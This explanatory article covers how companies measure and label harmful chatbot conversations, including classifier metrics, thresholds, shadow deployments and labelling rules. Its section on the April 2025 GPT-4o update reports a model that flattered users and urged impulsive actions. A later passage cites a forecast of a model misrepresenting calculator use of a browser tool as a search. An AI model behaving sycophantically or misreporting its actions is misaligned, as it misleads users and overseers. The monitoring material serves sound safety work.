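# Building evaluation and labelling systems for monitoring deployed chatbots

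## What is measured when a chatbot is monitored

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to reply to almost anything a user types. Most messages are harmless, but in a small share a user asks for help with a fraud, plans an attack on someone, or writes about wanting to die. Companies monitor their chatbots to find such conversations and respond to them. To know whether the response works, a company needs to know how many harmful conversations there are, how many of them its systems catch, and how often those systems act against people who did nothing wrong. Blocking messages and banning accounts does not produce these figures, so the company needs a separate measurement system.

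### The path of a conversation

The first protection against a harmful reply is the chatbot's own model, which its developer has trained to decline some requests and handle others with care. Safety classifiers run alongside it. Each is a model that reads a message or conversation, scores it for one defined kind of harm, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A flag can trigger an automatic response during the conversation or send the conversation to a human reviewer, who reads it later and decides what to do about the account.

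Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves Claude models with special instructions or extra training. Several run at once alongside the main conversation, each checking for a different kind of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words). In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. Anthropic also looks for patterns of violations across an account, and may warn the user or close the account. A separate check compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with those of known child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) repeats the description of the classifiers and adds that Anthropic also learns of violations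 from user reports.

Some flags lead to help instead of enforcement. In a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes a small classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. When it flags one, a banner appears with helplines and other support for the user's country. The classifier also flags fiction centred on suicide. Flagging a short story is probably a mistake if the classifier is meant to find people in danger, but may well be right if it is meant to find moments when a helpline number might be useful.

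People review cases where the consequences are more serious. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in light of the surrounding conversation and earlier behaviour, because automated systems can pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation, or find a violation that leads to a ban, which the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people. Milder measures include warnings and limits on sharing content, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

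A safeguard here is anything that changes what happens to a user in order to reduce harm. This includes the model's training, steered replies, banners and bans.

### Acting on harm and measuring it

A measurement system, by contrast, produces estimates and changes nothing for the user whose conversation it examines. The same classifier can trigger a banner and help count cases, but a company cannot find out what the classifier misses from its own output.

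*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, separates the classifier's errors from failures of the whole system. The safeguards were the chatbot's own replies and a classifier that displayed a crisis banner. To check them, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly drawn conversations without knowing what the classifier had flagged. The study's main measure was the share of clinician-confirmed cases of suicidal thinking or self-injury in which neither the banner nor the chatbot offered crisis resources. This differs from the classifier's miss rate because a case the classifier misses does not count as a system failure if the chatbot gives the user a helpline number anyway.

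Anthropic likewise describes monitoring many conversations after they have happened, partly to learn how common particular harms are. One tool groups conversations into broad topics without exposing individual ones. Another summarises many interactions to find misuse that is visible only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign in which each request looks ordinary.

### Four outcomes and an example

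When a classifier checks a conversation for harm, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive is a harmful conversation that the classifier flags, and a false positive is a harmless one that it flags. A false negative is a harmful conversation that it does not flag, and a true negative is a harmless one that it does not flag.

An invented example gives these terms some size. Suppose that a chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations a day and that 0.1% of them are harmful under the company's definition. This share is the prevalence. A classifier flags 80% of the harmful conversations and 0.5% of the harmless ones. One day then looks like this:

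| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 (true positives) | 4,995 (false positives) | 5,795 |
| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives) | 994,005 (true negatives) | 994,205 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Three rates describe the classifier, and each has a different denominator:

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags: 800 of 1,000, or 80%.
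- The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags: 4,995 of 999,000, or 0.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful: 800 of 5,795, or 13.8%.

A false positive rate of 0.5% means that the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. In the example, there are nearly a million harmless conversations, and these false flags make up 86% of all flags. People often misread the rate as meaning that only 0.5% of flags are wrong.

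Accuracy, the share of all conversations that the classifier sorts correctly, is close to useless here. The classifier sorts 994,805 conversations correctly, an accuracy of 99.5%. A classifier that never flagged anything would miss all 1,000 harmful conversations and still score higher, at 99.9%.

The prevalence of 0.1% is an assumption, but a plausible one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) initially estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent, and that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. For signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users. A prevalence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts messages, conversations or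 users, and over what period. OpenAI also warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

The low precision in the example follows from arithmetic, and a company would meet it even with a rather good classifier. Precision depends on recall, on the false positive rate and on prevalence:

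precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the example's figures, this is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.004995), or 13.8%. For the same classifier, it would be 1.6% if 0.01% of conversations were harmful, 61.8% if 1% were, and 99.4% on a test set where half the cases were harmful. This dependence on prevalence is called the base-rate effect.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, of which about 20 come from real attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Better detection hardly helped, and Axelsson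 concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than missed attacks do. Similarly, in the chatbot example, raising recall from 80% to 100% lifts precision only from 13.8% to 16.7%. For half of the flags to be right at 80% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.08%.

Tests on balanced datasets conceal how much precision falls when harmful messages are rare. In a commissioned study, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens text for fraud and abuse on synthetic messages, about half of them harmful. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up money, passwords or access), the service had 95.7% precision, 92.5% recall and a 4.3% false positive rate. If only 1% of real messages were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 18%. Tuzhykov reports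 a more cautious figure of 8.3%, based on the unfavourable ends of the statistical uncertainty ranges for recall and the false positive rate. The harmless test messages were deliberately hard, many of them near copies of harmful ones, so ordinary traffic might well produce fewer false alarms. This is a reason to measure the false positive rate on a platform's own traffic, as the study recommends.

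Whether a precision of 13.8% is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. Showing a helpline banner to 4,995 people who did not need it does them little harm, but 4,995 mistaken bans a day would be intolerable. Flagging helps human reviewers find harm, since about one in seven flagged conversations is harmful, compared with one in a thousand in all traffic. But at an assumed three minutes each, reviewing 5,795 flags takes 290 hours a day. Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Axelsson believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. He did not test this, but a company that relies on reviewers has reason to take it seriously.

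### What the threshold trades

Most classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold score at which it flags a conversation. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones. At the extremes, flagging everything gives 100% recall and a 100% false positive rate, while flagging nothing gives 0% for both. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall when it detects conversations about mental health.

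The table below adds two invented settings to the running example. The classifier and the traffic stay the same, and only the threshold moves.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 400 | 999 | 37.5% |
| Running example | 80% | 0.5% | 800 | 200 | 4,995 | 13.8% |
| Lower | 95% | 3% | 950 | 50 | 29,970 | 3.1% |

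Comparing neighbouring rows shows how many false flags come with each extra catch. Moving from the higher threshold to the middle one catches 200 more harmful conversations but adds 3,996 false flags, or about 20 for each extra catch. Moving from the middle threshold to the lower one catches another 150, with about 167 false flags for each. No formula determines which threshold to choose. A company might accept the lower threshold for showing a banner but require the higher one, followed by human review, before closing an account.

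A badly placed threshold can also make a good classifier miss harmful cases. On gambling harm, the service that Tuzhykov tested gave every harmful English case a higher risk score than every harmless one, yet it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful cases. A better threshold would have caught all of them with no false positives, at least on those 236 synthetic messages. Anyone who looked only at the recommended actions would have concluded that the classifier could not recognise the missed cases.

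### What a company can see

The tables above show all four outcomes because the example is invented. A real company would see only the 5,795 flags. Reviewers can read the flagged conversations to work out the precision and to prevent mistaken flags from leading to mistaken bans. The 200 harmful conversations that the classifier missed never reach the reviewers. They are scattered among 994,205 unflagged conversations, at a rate of about one in 5,000. Without some way of finding them, the company doesn't know the classifier's recall or the true prevalence of harmful conversations.

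Enforcement counts do not fill the gap. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned on appeal. Roughly one appeal in nine succeeded, but this does not give the precision of the bans, because users who appeal may differ from those who do not. The figures also leave out accounts that broke the rules undetected. A rise in bans could come from more abuse, better detection or a lower threshold. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 goes a little further. It states that human raters periodically check the output of the automated systems, and that a new moderation model improved by 42% on an internal test. The improvement was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how many flags were wrong,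 or how much harm was missed, at the threshold in use.

A system that can supply the missing numbers starts with written labelling rules, which turn a safety policy into decisions that different readers can make in the same way. Experts apply the rules to a fixed set of examples, called a golden dataset, and the company scores all other labellers and classifiers against it. Trained people then label many more conversations, and a more expert reviewer settles disputes. An LLM judge, a language model that labels in place of a human, extends the work to volumes that no team could read. The company estimates prevalence and recall from random samples of live traffic. Tests on adversarial inputs, messages written to obtain harmful output while avoiding detection, show how far recall drops when users try to evade the classifier. User ratings, reports and appeals provide more cases for improving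 the classifiers. Statistical checks help distinguish a real change in harm from chance, or from drift in the traffic, the policy or the labellers. Because all of this involves examining private conversations, the system also needs rules on who may read what, and some way for outsiders to check the results.

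## Why measurement should come before the safeguard

If a company adds a safeguard as soon as it learns its chatbot is mishandling some conversations, it will have no earlier measurements to compare against and cannot tell whether the safeguard works. Conversations after the launch cannot supply that baseline, because the safeguard has already changed them.

Suppose the company in the running example launches a crisis banner. A month later, reviewers estimate that 300 harmful conversations a day still end without any offer of help. If the figure was 900 before the launch, it has fallen a great deal, though something else may have changed in the same month. If it was 310, the banner has achieved almost nothing. The company can't tell which happened unless it measured the figure before the launch or kept the earlier conversations so that it can measure it now.

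A safeguard changes what there is to measure. If a classifier blocks a message, reviewers have no reply to judge. Some users will open new accounts after the company closes theirs, and others may reword their requests until nothing flags them. A person who sees a crisis banner may call the helpline or just stop writing openly about suicide. A fall in flags after the launch could reflect any of these changes.

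Without labels, a company can choose a threshold that produces a manageable number of flags, but it can only guess how many of those flags fall on people who did nothing wrong. The 5,795 daily flags in the example contain 800 harmful conversations, but the same total could contain only 80. Reading 200 flags drawn at random would take reviewers ten hours at three minutes each, and they would find about 28 harmful conversations in the first case and about three in the second.

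Measuring first can also change the safeguard's design. InfoQ quotes an engineer at the delivery company DoorDash who calls measurement "the boring step that everyone wants to skip". His team ran its messages through an existing model, without acting on the results, to see which kinds of unsafe message they included. Only a low single-digit percentage were unsafe, so the team put a lightweight filter at the front of its system and trained a small, fast classifier on the data it had just collected.

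### OpenAI's five steps

In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI describes a process with five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the different types of potential harm.
2. Begin to measure it, using evaluations, data from real conversations and user research.
3. Validate the approach by asking outside mental health and safety experts to review the definitions and policies.
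4. Mitigate the risks by retraining the model and changing the product.
5. Continue measuring, to check that the changes improved safety, and repeat where needed.

Mitigation is the fourth step in OpenAI's process, but the second step is only to "begin" measuring, so OpenAI does not wait for finished measurements before it acts. The outside review is important because OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach the model how to respond and to track how well it does, so a mistake in a guide would end up in both the model and its test. Measuring early also gave OpenAI figures for the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, which allowed it to report that undesired responses had fallen after the October update.

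OpenAI did not always put measurement before the safeguard. In spring 2025, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress in conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

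### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

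OpenAI trains such updates in two stages. The model first learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then writes its own responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

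OpenAI tested the update a good deal. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

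No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so the lack of a known method did not prevent OpenAI from testing for it.

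Some testers were uneasy about an update that had done well in A/B tests, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees' account is right, people inside OpenAI had identified the problem before the launch but had no measurement of it to set against the A/B results.

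By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It later said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even on indirect or qualitative evidence alone. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

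Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates. Since OpenAI had not been testing for sycophancy at launch, it had no launch scores it could use to identify which earlier version was safe to restore.

The April update is evidence that a company can overrule people who have noticed a harm when results on everything else are good. This is narrower than the case for measuring before adding a safeguard, because the update was not a safeguard and OpenAI did have measurements. Its A/B test was misleading because users liked the fault. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had a sycophancy test. But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asks what such a test would have shown,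 since the update might have passed a weak one.

A usable baseline for sycophancy has to be broken down by subject. According to Anthropic figures quoted in Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A company that tracked only the overall figure could easily miss that an update had made relationship advice much more sycophantic.

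### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a classifier runs on live traffic and records what it would have flagged, without changing what users see. Reviewers label a random sample of the flags to measure the classifier's precision. They also label a random sample of all traffic, flagged or not, to measure how often the harm occurs and how often the chatbot already handles it well. These figures are the baseline, and the company repeats the measurements after the safeguard launches, using the same definition and sampling method. It can also apply several thresholds to the recorded scores and count how many banners, reviews or bans each would have produced.

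Hospitals use the same method, often called a "silent trial", and one case shows how far a good test result can mislead. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructed kidneys in infants. On earlier data, its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.90. On new patients, with clinicians unable to see the predictions, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After the developers corrected for this, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that was also run in shadow first, and its developers used the results to choose settings and prepare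 the safety documents.

Shadow runs can catch simpler mistakes too. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an automated system built on a language model. One rule looked for repeated boilerplate, a sign of fabricated content. On its first run with real data, the rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared, an error that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed it that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is good evidence about false alarms on this traffic, but not about whether the monitor would catch a real fabrication, which the developers had tested on only six offline cases.

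*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives the clearest published example for a chatbot. It describes an Anthropic system that stops Claude from helping with dangerous requests, such as those about chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic ran the system in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Even without labels, this rate shows that the system would have wrongly refused at most 500 queries per million, but it doesn't show how many of those 500 refusals would have been wrong.

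The size of the improvement depends on which older figure one uses. The paper contrasts 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system, a fall of 87%. Its comparison table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, a fall of about a third. The 0.38% may also measure something different, since Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the earlier system's effect as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, not as the share of all queries refused. A company that wants to claim an improvement should decide beforehand which figure to compare against.

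A shadow deployment can't show what happens once the safeguard acts, such as whether users ignore a banner or get around a block. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, therefore treats silent trials as a way to study a model's behaviour safely before randomised trials measure its effect on patients. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends releasing safety-critical systems in stages, starting with offline tests, then a shadow deployment, then a small share of live traffic. Full release follows only after the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to roll back. Chatbot companies will have to work out many of the details themselves. Even in medicine, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that the terms vary and that formal guidance is missing.

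When the safeguard is a retrained chatbot, there is no separate classifier to run in the background. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another way to measure the effect before launch. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader with fixed instructions counts each kind of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast its rate after launch, and the same grader then checks real traffic. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

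Forecasts made before release can be far off. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2. They also compared the simulation with assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 for 11 of the 20, and the simulation was closer for 8 of those. So past rates are a decent forecast where little changes, and the simulation adds most where rates do change. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The method also would not have given a rate for sycophancy in April 2025 unless someone had written a grader for it.

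### When people are being harmed now

The strongest objection to measuring first is that people may be harmed during the wait. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them ended up in hospital, and three died. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people a week, given Hill and Valentino-DeVries's figure of 800 million weekly users. The DoorDash engineer wanted "a couple of months" to study the data. In the running example, there would be 60,000 harmful conversations in two months, and a classifier with 80% recall could have shown a helpline number in 48,000 of them.

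The objection is stronger for shadow deployment, in which a company records the danger signs a classifier flags without responding to them. Doctors continue treating patients during a hospital's silent trial, but a chatbot user in crisis may have nobody to turn to except the chatbot.

For a crisis banner, the objection holds, at least against the strict version of the rule. The same two months would produce roughly 300,000 false flags, which is tolerable if each one shows a banner but not if each one bans an account. The case for labels and a shadow run first is stronger the more a mistake hurts the user and the harder it is to undo.

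A company facing urgent harm can launch a coarse safeguard straight away if it keeps the means to judge it later. It might show the banner at a low threshold while running stricter versions in shadow and saving the records it needs to reconstruct a baseline. A baseline from stored conversations may be less complete than a planned one, and the first banner may be badly worded or placed, but these problems are easier to accept than two months without a banner.

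### What to build first

The order depends on what the company cannot recover later. It can label an old conversation next year only if it has kept it. The table gives a workable minimum for the running example, with suggested quantities.

| Order | Build now | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | Every score, including those below the threshold, with the versions of the classifier and chatbot, the threshold and the action taken | Dashboards and automatic alerts |
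| 2. Random sample | 100,000 conversations from before the launch, then a fixed number each day, drawn regardless of score | Precise estimates of prevalence and recall |
| 3. Definition | One page on what counts as the harm, with borderline examples and the unit of counting | A full labelling manual |
| 4. Labelled set | 200 random flags, plus harmful cases already known from complaints | A golden dataset, a trained labelling team and an LLM judge |
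| 5. Coarse safeguard | A mild, reversible measure, with a tested way to switch it off | Automatic blocks and bans |

In an emergency, the company can launch the banner on the same day as the log if it has already saved its sample of earlier traffic. If it already stores conversations, it can draw that sample in an afternoon. It can then write the definition and add the first labels within the week.

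The sample is large because harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 2,000 random conversations would contain about two harmful ones, too few for a useful estimate of recall, while 100,000 would contain about 100. Reviewers don't need to read the whole sample in the first week, and better tools may find the harmful conversations later. Keeping so many private conversations is itself a risk, so the sample needs restricted access and a deletion date from the start.

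The 200 labelled flags are enough for a first decision. If 28 are harmful, the estimated precision is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. At any precision in that range, the company could defend the banner but not automatic bans. The company can also use labels to turn classifier scores into probabilities. Engineers at Instagram used human labels to estimate how likely a violation was at each score, then applied these probabilities to a whole experiment. According to Instagram Engineering, this gave a more statistically reliable estimate of a change's effect than either the labels or the classifier alone. With 200 labels, the company could do this only for a few broad bands of scores, and it would need to recheck the probabilities whenever the classifier changed.

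Adversarial tests can wait when the users at risk are mostly people in distress, who have little reason to evade a classifier that offers them help. A safeguard against fraud or weapons-making needs these tests soon, because the people it targets will try to get past it once they notice it.

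## Turning a safety policy into rules for labelling

A company's policy may require its chatbot to respond safely to people at risk of suicide. That is clear enough as a public commitment, but two people using it to label conversations would soon disagree, perhaps over whether a song lyric about dying or a remark about an overdose ten years ago indicates risk.

A short definition does little to help labellers agree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 60 people, split into three equal groups, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. On average, people who went by personal feeling agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for people given a short definition of hate speech and 93.7% for people given detailed guidelines. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement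 expected by chance, was 0.20, 0.15 and 0.78 respectively. A company that starts with a one-page definition in an emergency should therefore expect its early labels to be noisy.

Twenty people can apply a bad rule consistently, so high agreement doesn't make the rule right. But written guidelines at least let outsiders see the rule and dispute it. Asking people for their own views is useful for other purposes, such as finding out how opinions about hate speech vary.

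### How much depends on the definition

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted mental health conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to publication. A language model scored 620,699 ChatGPT conversations on how central mental health was, whether the user wanted help, how clinical the language was and how severe the distress was. A narrow definition, which required an identifiable real person to be explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, matched 1,317 conversations (0.21%). A broad definition, which included any conversation that touched on mental health, even in passing, matched 30,394 (4.90%). Both counts used the same conversations and classifier, so the 23-fold difference came from the definition.

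The comparison between the broad and narrow definitions is more convincing than either percentage. To check the classifier, two people coded 370 randomly selected conversations as related to mental health or not, and a third settled the 22 disagreements. Against these labels, the classifier had 87% sensitivity, 95% specificity (a 5% false positive rate) and 67% precision. These rates imply it flagged about 50 of the 370 conversations, or nearly 14%, far more than the 4.90% it found under the broad definition. Either the yes-or-no label was looser than the broad definition or the sample was unusual. The check also provides almost no evidence of the classifier's accuracy under the narrow definition, because at a prevalence of 0.21%, a random sample of 370 would contain about one matching conversation.

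The percentages also don't carry over to chatbots in general. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat's users are anonymous, so it is unclear how representative they are. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that the way WildChat collects its data may encourage people to use it for more sensitive or forbidden tasks.

McBain and colleagues recommend reporting three tiers separately: crisis or high-risk conversations, conversations framed in clinical terms, and broader talk about feelings and relationships. This would be more useful than a single "mental health" figure because a company has to check different things in each tier. In a crisis, it has to check whether the chatbot directs the user to help; in a clinical conversation, whether the chatbot's advice is accurate; and in broader talk, whether the user is becoming dependent on the chatbot.

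### What a taxonomy contains

A taxonomy divides a policy area into defined categories and gives labellers rules for sorting cases into them. OpenAI uses taxonomies that describe both the signs to look for in a sensitive conversation and the replies it wants from the model. Its taxonomy for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment to the chatbot that harms the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

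Definitions have to refer to things a labeller can see in the text. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether conversations with Claude could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mainly labelled the potential for distortion. They looked separately for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude had drafted.

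Each category also has four severity levels. For distorted beliefs, the level is "none" if Claude gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings, "mild" if it lets a minor factual error pass, "moderate" if it validates a questionable belief, and "severe" if it confirms a delusion or makes something up. Some of the other scales depend on words such as "occasionally" and "regularly", which two readers could easily interpret differently.

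When Sharma and colleagues compared their LLM judge with human labellers, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Many of the study's results count conversations rated moderate or severe, so a disagreement between mild and moderate changes those results but still passes the test.

Lists of included and excluded cases address mistakes that a definition alone would allow. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) describes a first screen of 4,359 conversations for mental health content. Experts later found that it had missed about 6%, mostly in a few recognisable types of conversation. The instructions for the second screen therefore explicitly include overdose, substance use, general mental health questions from people who are not in distress, and relevant conversations in any language. They also let the labeller mark a case as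 "clear", "possible" or "no", and clinicians review the cases marked "clear" or "possible".

Exclusions matter just as much for the reported numbers. OpenAI traced a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content to requests to translate text containing such content. Its policies allow these translations, but the test had counted them as failures.

### The user's risk and the model's reply

The user's risk and the quality of the reply need separate labels, because either can change without the other. If a company recorded only "harmful conversation", an improved model could make it look as though fewer users were suicidal. With two labels, the company can count the users at risk and calculate what share of them received a poor reply.

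OpenAI estimates how common signs of distress are among users and in messages, and separately tests whether the model's output breaks policy. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of these tests, with separate categories for self-harm intent and self-harm instructions.

Sharma and colleagues label a user's vulnerability separately from distorted beliefs, but their published summary of the scale for value judgements mixes the user's behaviour with the model's. A conversation counts as "none" if Claude helps the user think through their own values without imposing a judgement, and as "severe" if the user systematically hands moral decisions to Claude. A conversation in which the user keeps asking for verdicts and Claude keeps declining fits both descriptions.

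### An example: self-harm in fiction, the past and the present

Suppose a company wants to label whether the user is at risk of suicide or self-harm. The rule below is invented, and clinicians would need to write or check a real one. It has four levels: no sign of risk to the user, past risk only, present thoughts or behaviour, and a present plan or intention. Sadness alone does not count as risk, and risk to a friend or relative gets its own label.

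| What the user writes | User's risk | The reply fails if it... |
|---|---|---|
| A short story whose narrator harms herself, with a request for help with the ending | None | gives usable instructions, or refuses to discuss the story at all |
| "I used to cut myself at school, but that was ten years ago" | Past | treats this as an emergency |
| "I tried to kill myself last month" | Present | treats the danger as over |
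| "I've started cutting again" | Present | offers no support or route to help |
| A story whose narrator has the user's name and job, with a question about whether the method would really work | Present | answers the question |
| "I'm going to do it tonight" | Plan or intention | does not urge immediate help |

Grammatical tense is a poor guide to whether a user is at risk now, because someone who attempted suicide last month writes about it in the past tense but may still be in danger. The rule for labelling present risk therefore needs a cut-off, such as counting any attempt in the past 12 months, and clinicians should choose the period.

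For fiction, the labeller has to decide whether a real person may be at risk, a test similar to the one in McBain and colleagues' narrow definition. Under this rule, a story counts as present risk if its details match what the user has revealed about themselves, or if the user asks for something that matters only outside the story. This will still flag some novelists who only want to be accurate. If labellers also mark doubtful cases as "uncertain", the company can report the count with and without them.

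Anthropic's crisis banner also appears for fiction about suicide. A company with a banner like this could label such fiction separately. This would let it check that the banner works without counting fiction writers in its estimate of people in danger.

### Messages, exchanges, conversations and users

A labeller can judge one message, an exchange (a user's message and the chatbot's reply), a whole conversation, or everything a user writes over a period. The best choice depends on the question. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) describes labelling the topics of whole conversations, and labelling individual user turns in conversations where people seemed distressed. To find out whether ChatGPT had recommended a professional, the researchers labelled exchanges, because the answer depends on both the user's message and the reply.

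Labelling a whole conversation based on the labels of its messages can introduce errors. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers for emotional cues, some of which labelled whole conversations and others single messages or exchanges. They counted a conversation as positive if any message or exchange in it was positive, and noted that this makes false positives more likely in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of harmless conversations with 10 messages, but 39% of those with 100. A company that used this rule might conclude that long conversations are more often harmful when the difference is due to classifier errors.

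The unit being labelled also changes the reported prevalence, even when every label is correct. Suppose 10,000 weekly users each have five conversations and send ten messages in each. Fifteen users mention suicidal intent, each in four messages of a single conversation. The prevalence is then 0.15% of users, 0.03% of conversations and 0.012% of user messages.

OpenAI's suicide figures from October 2025 use different definitions as well as different units. The figure of 0.15% of weekly users counts only explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while the figure of 0.05% of messages also counts implicit indicators and suicidal thinking. So dividing one by the other does not show how many such messages each person writes.

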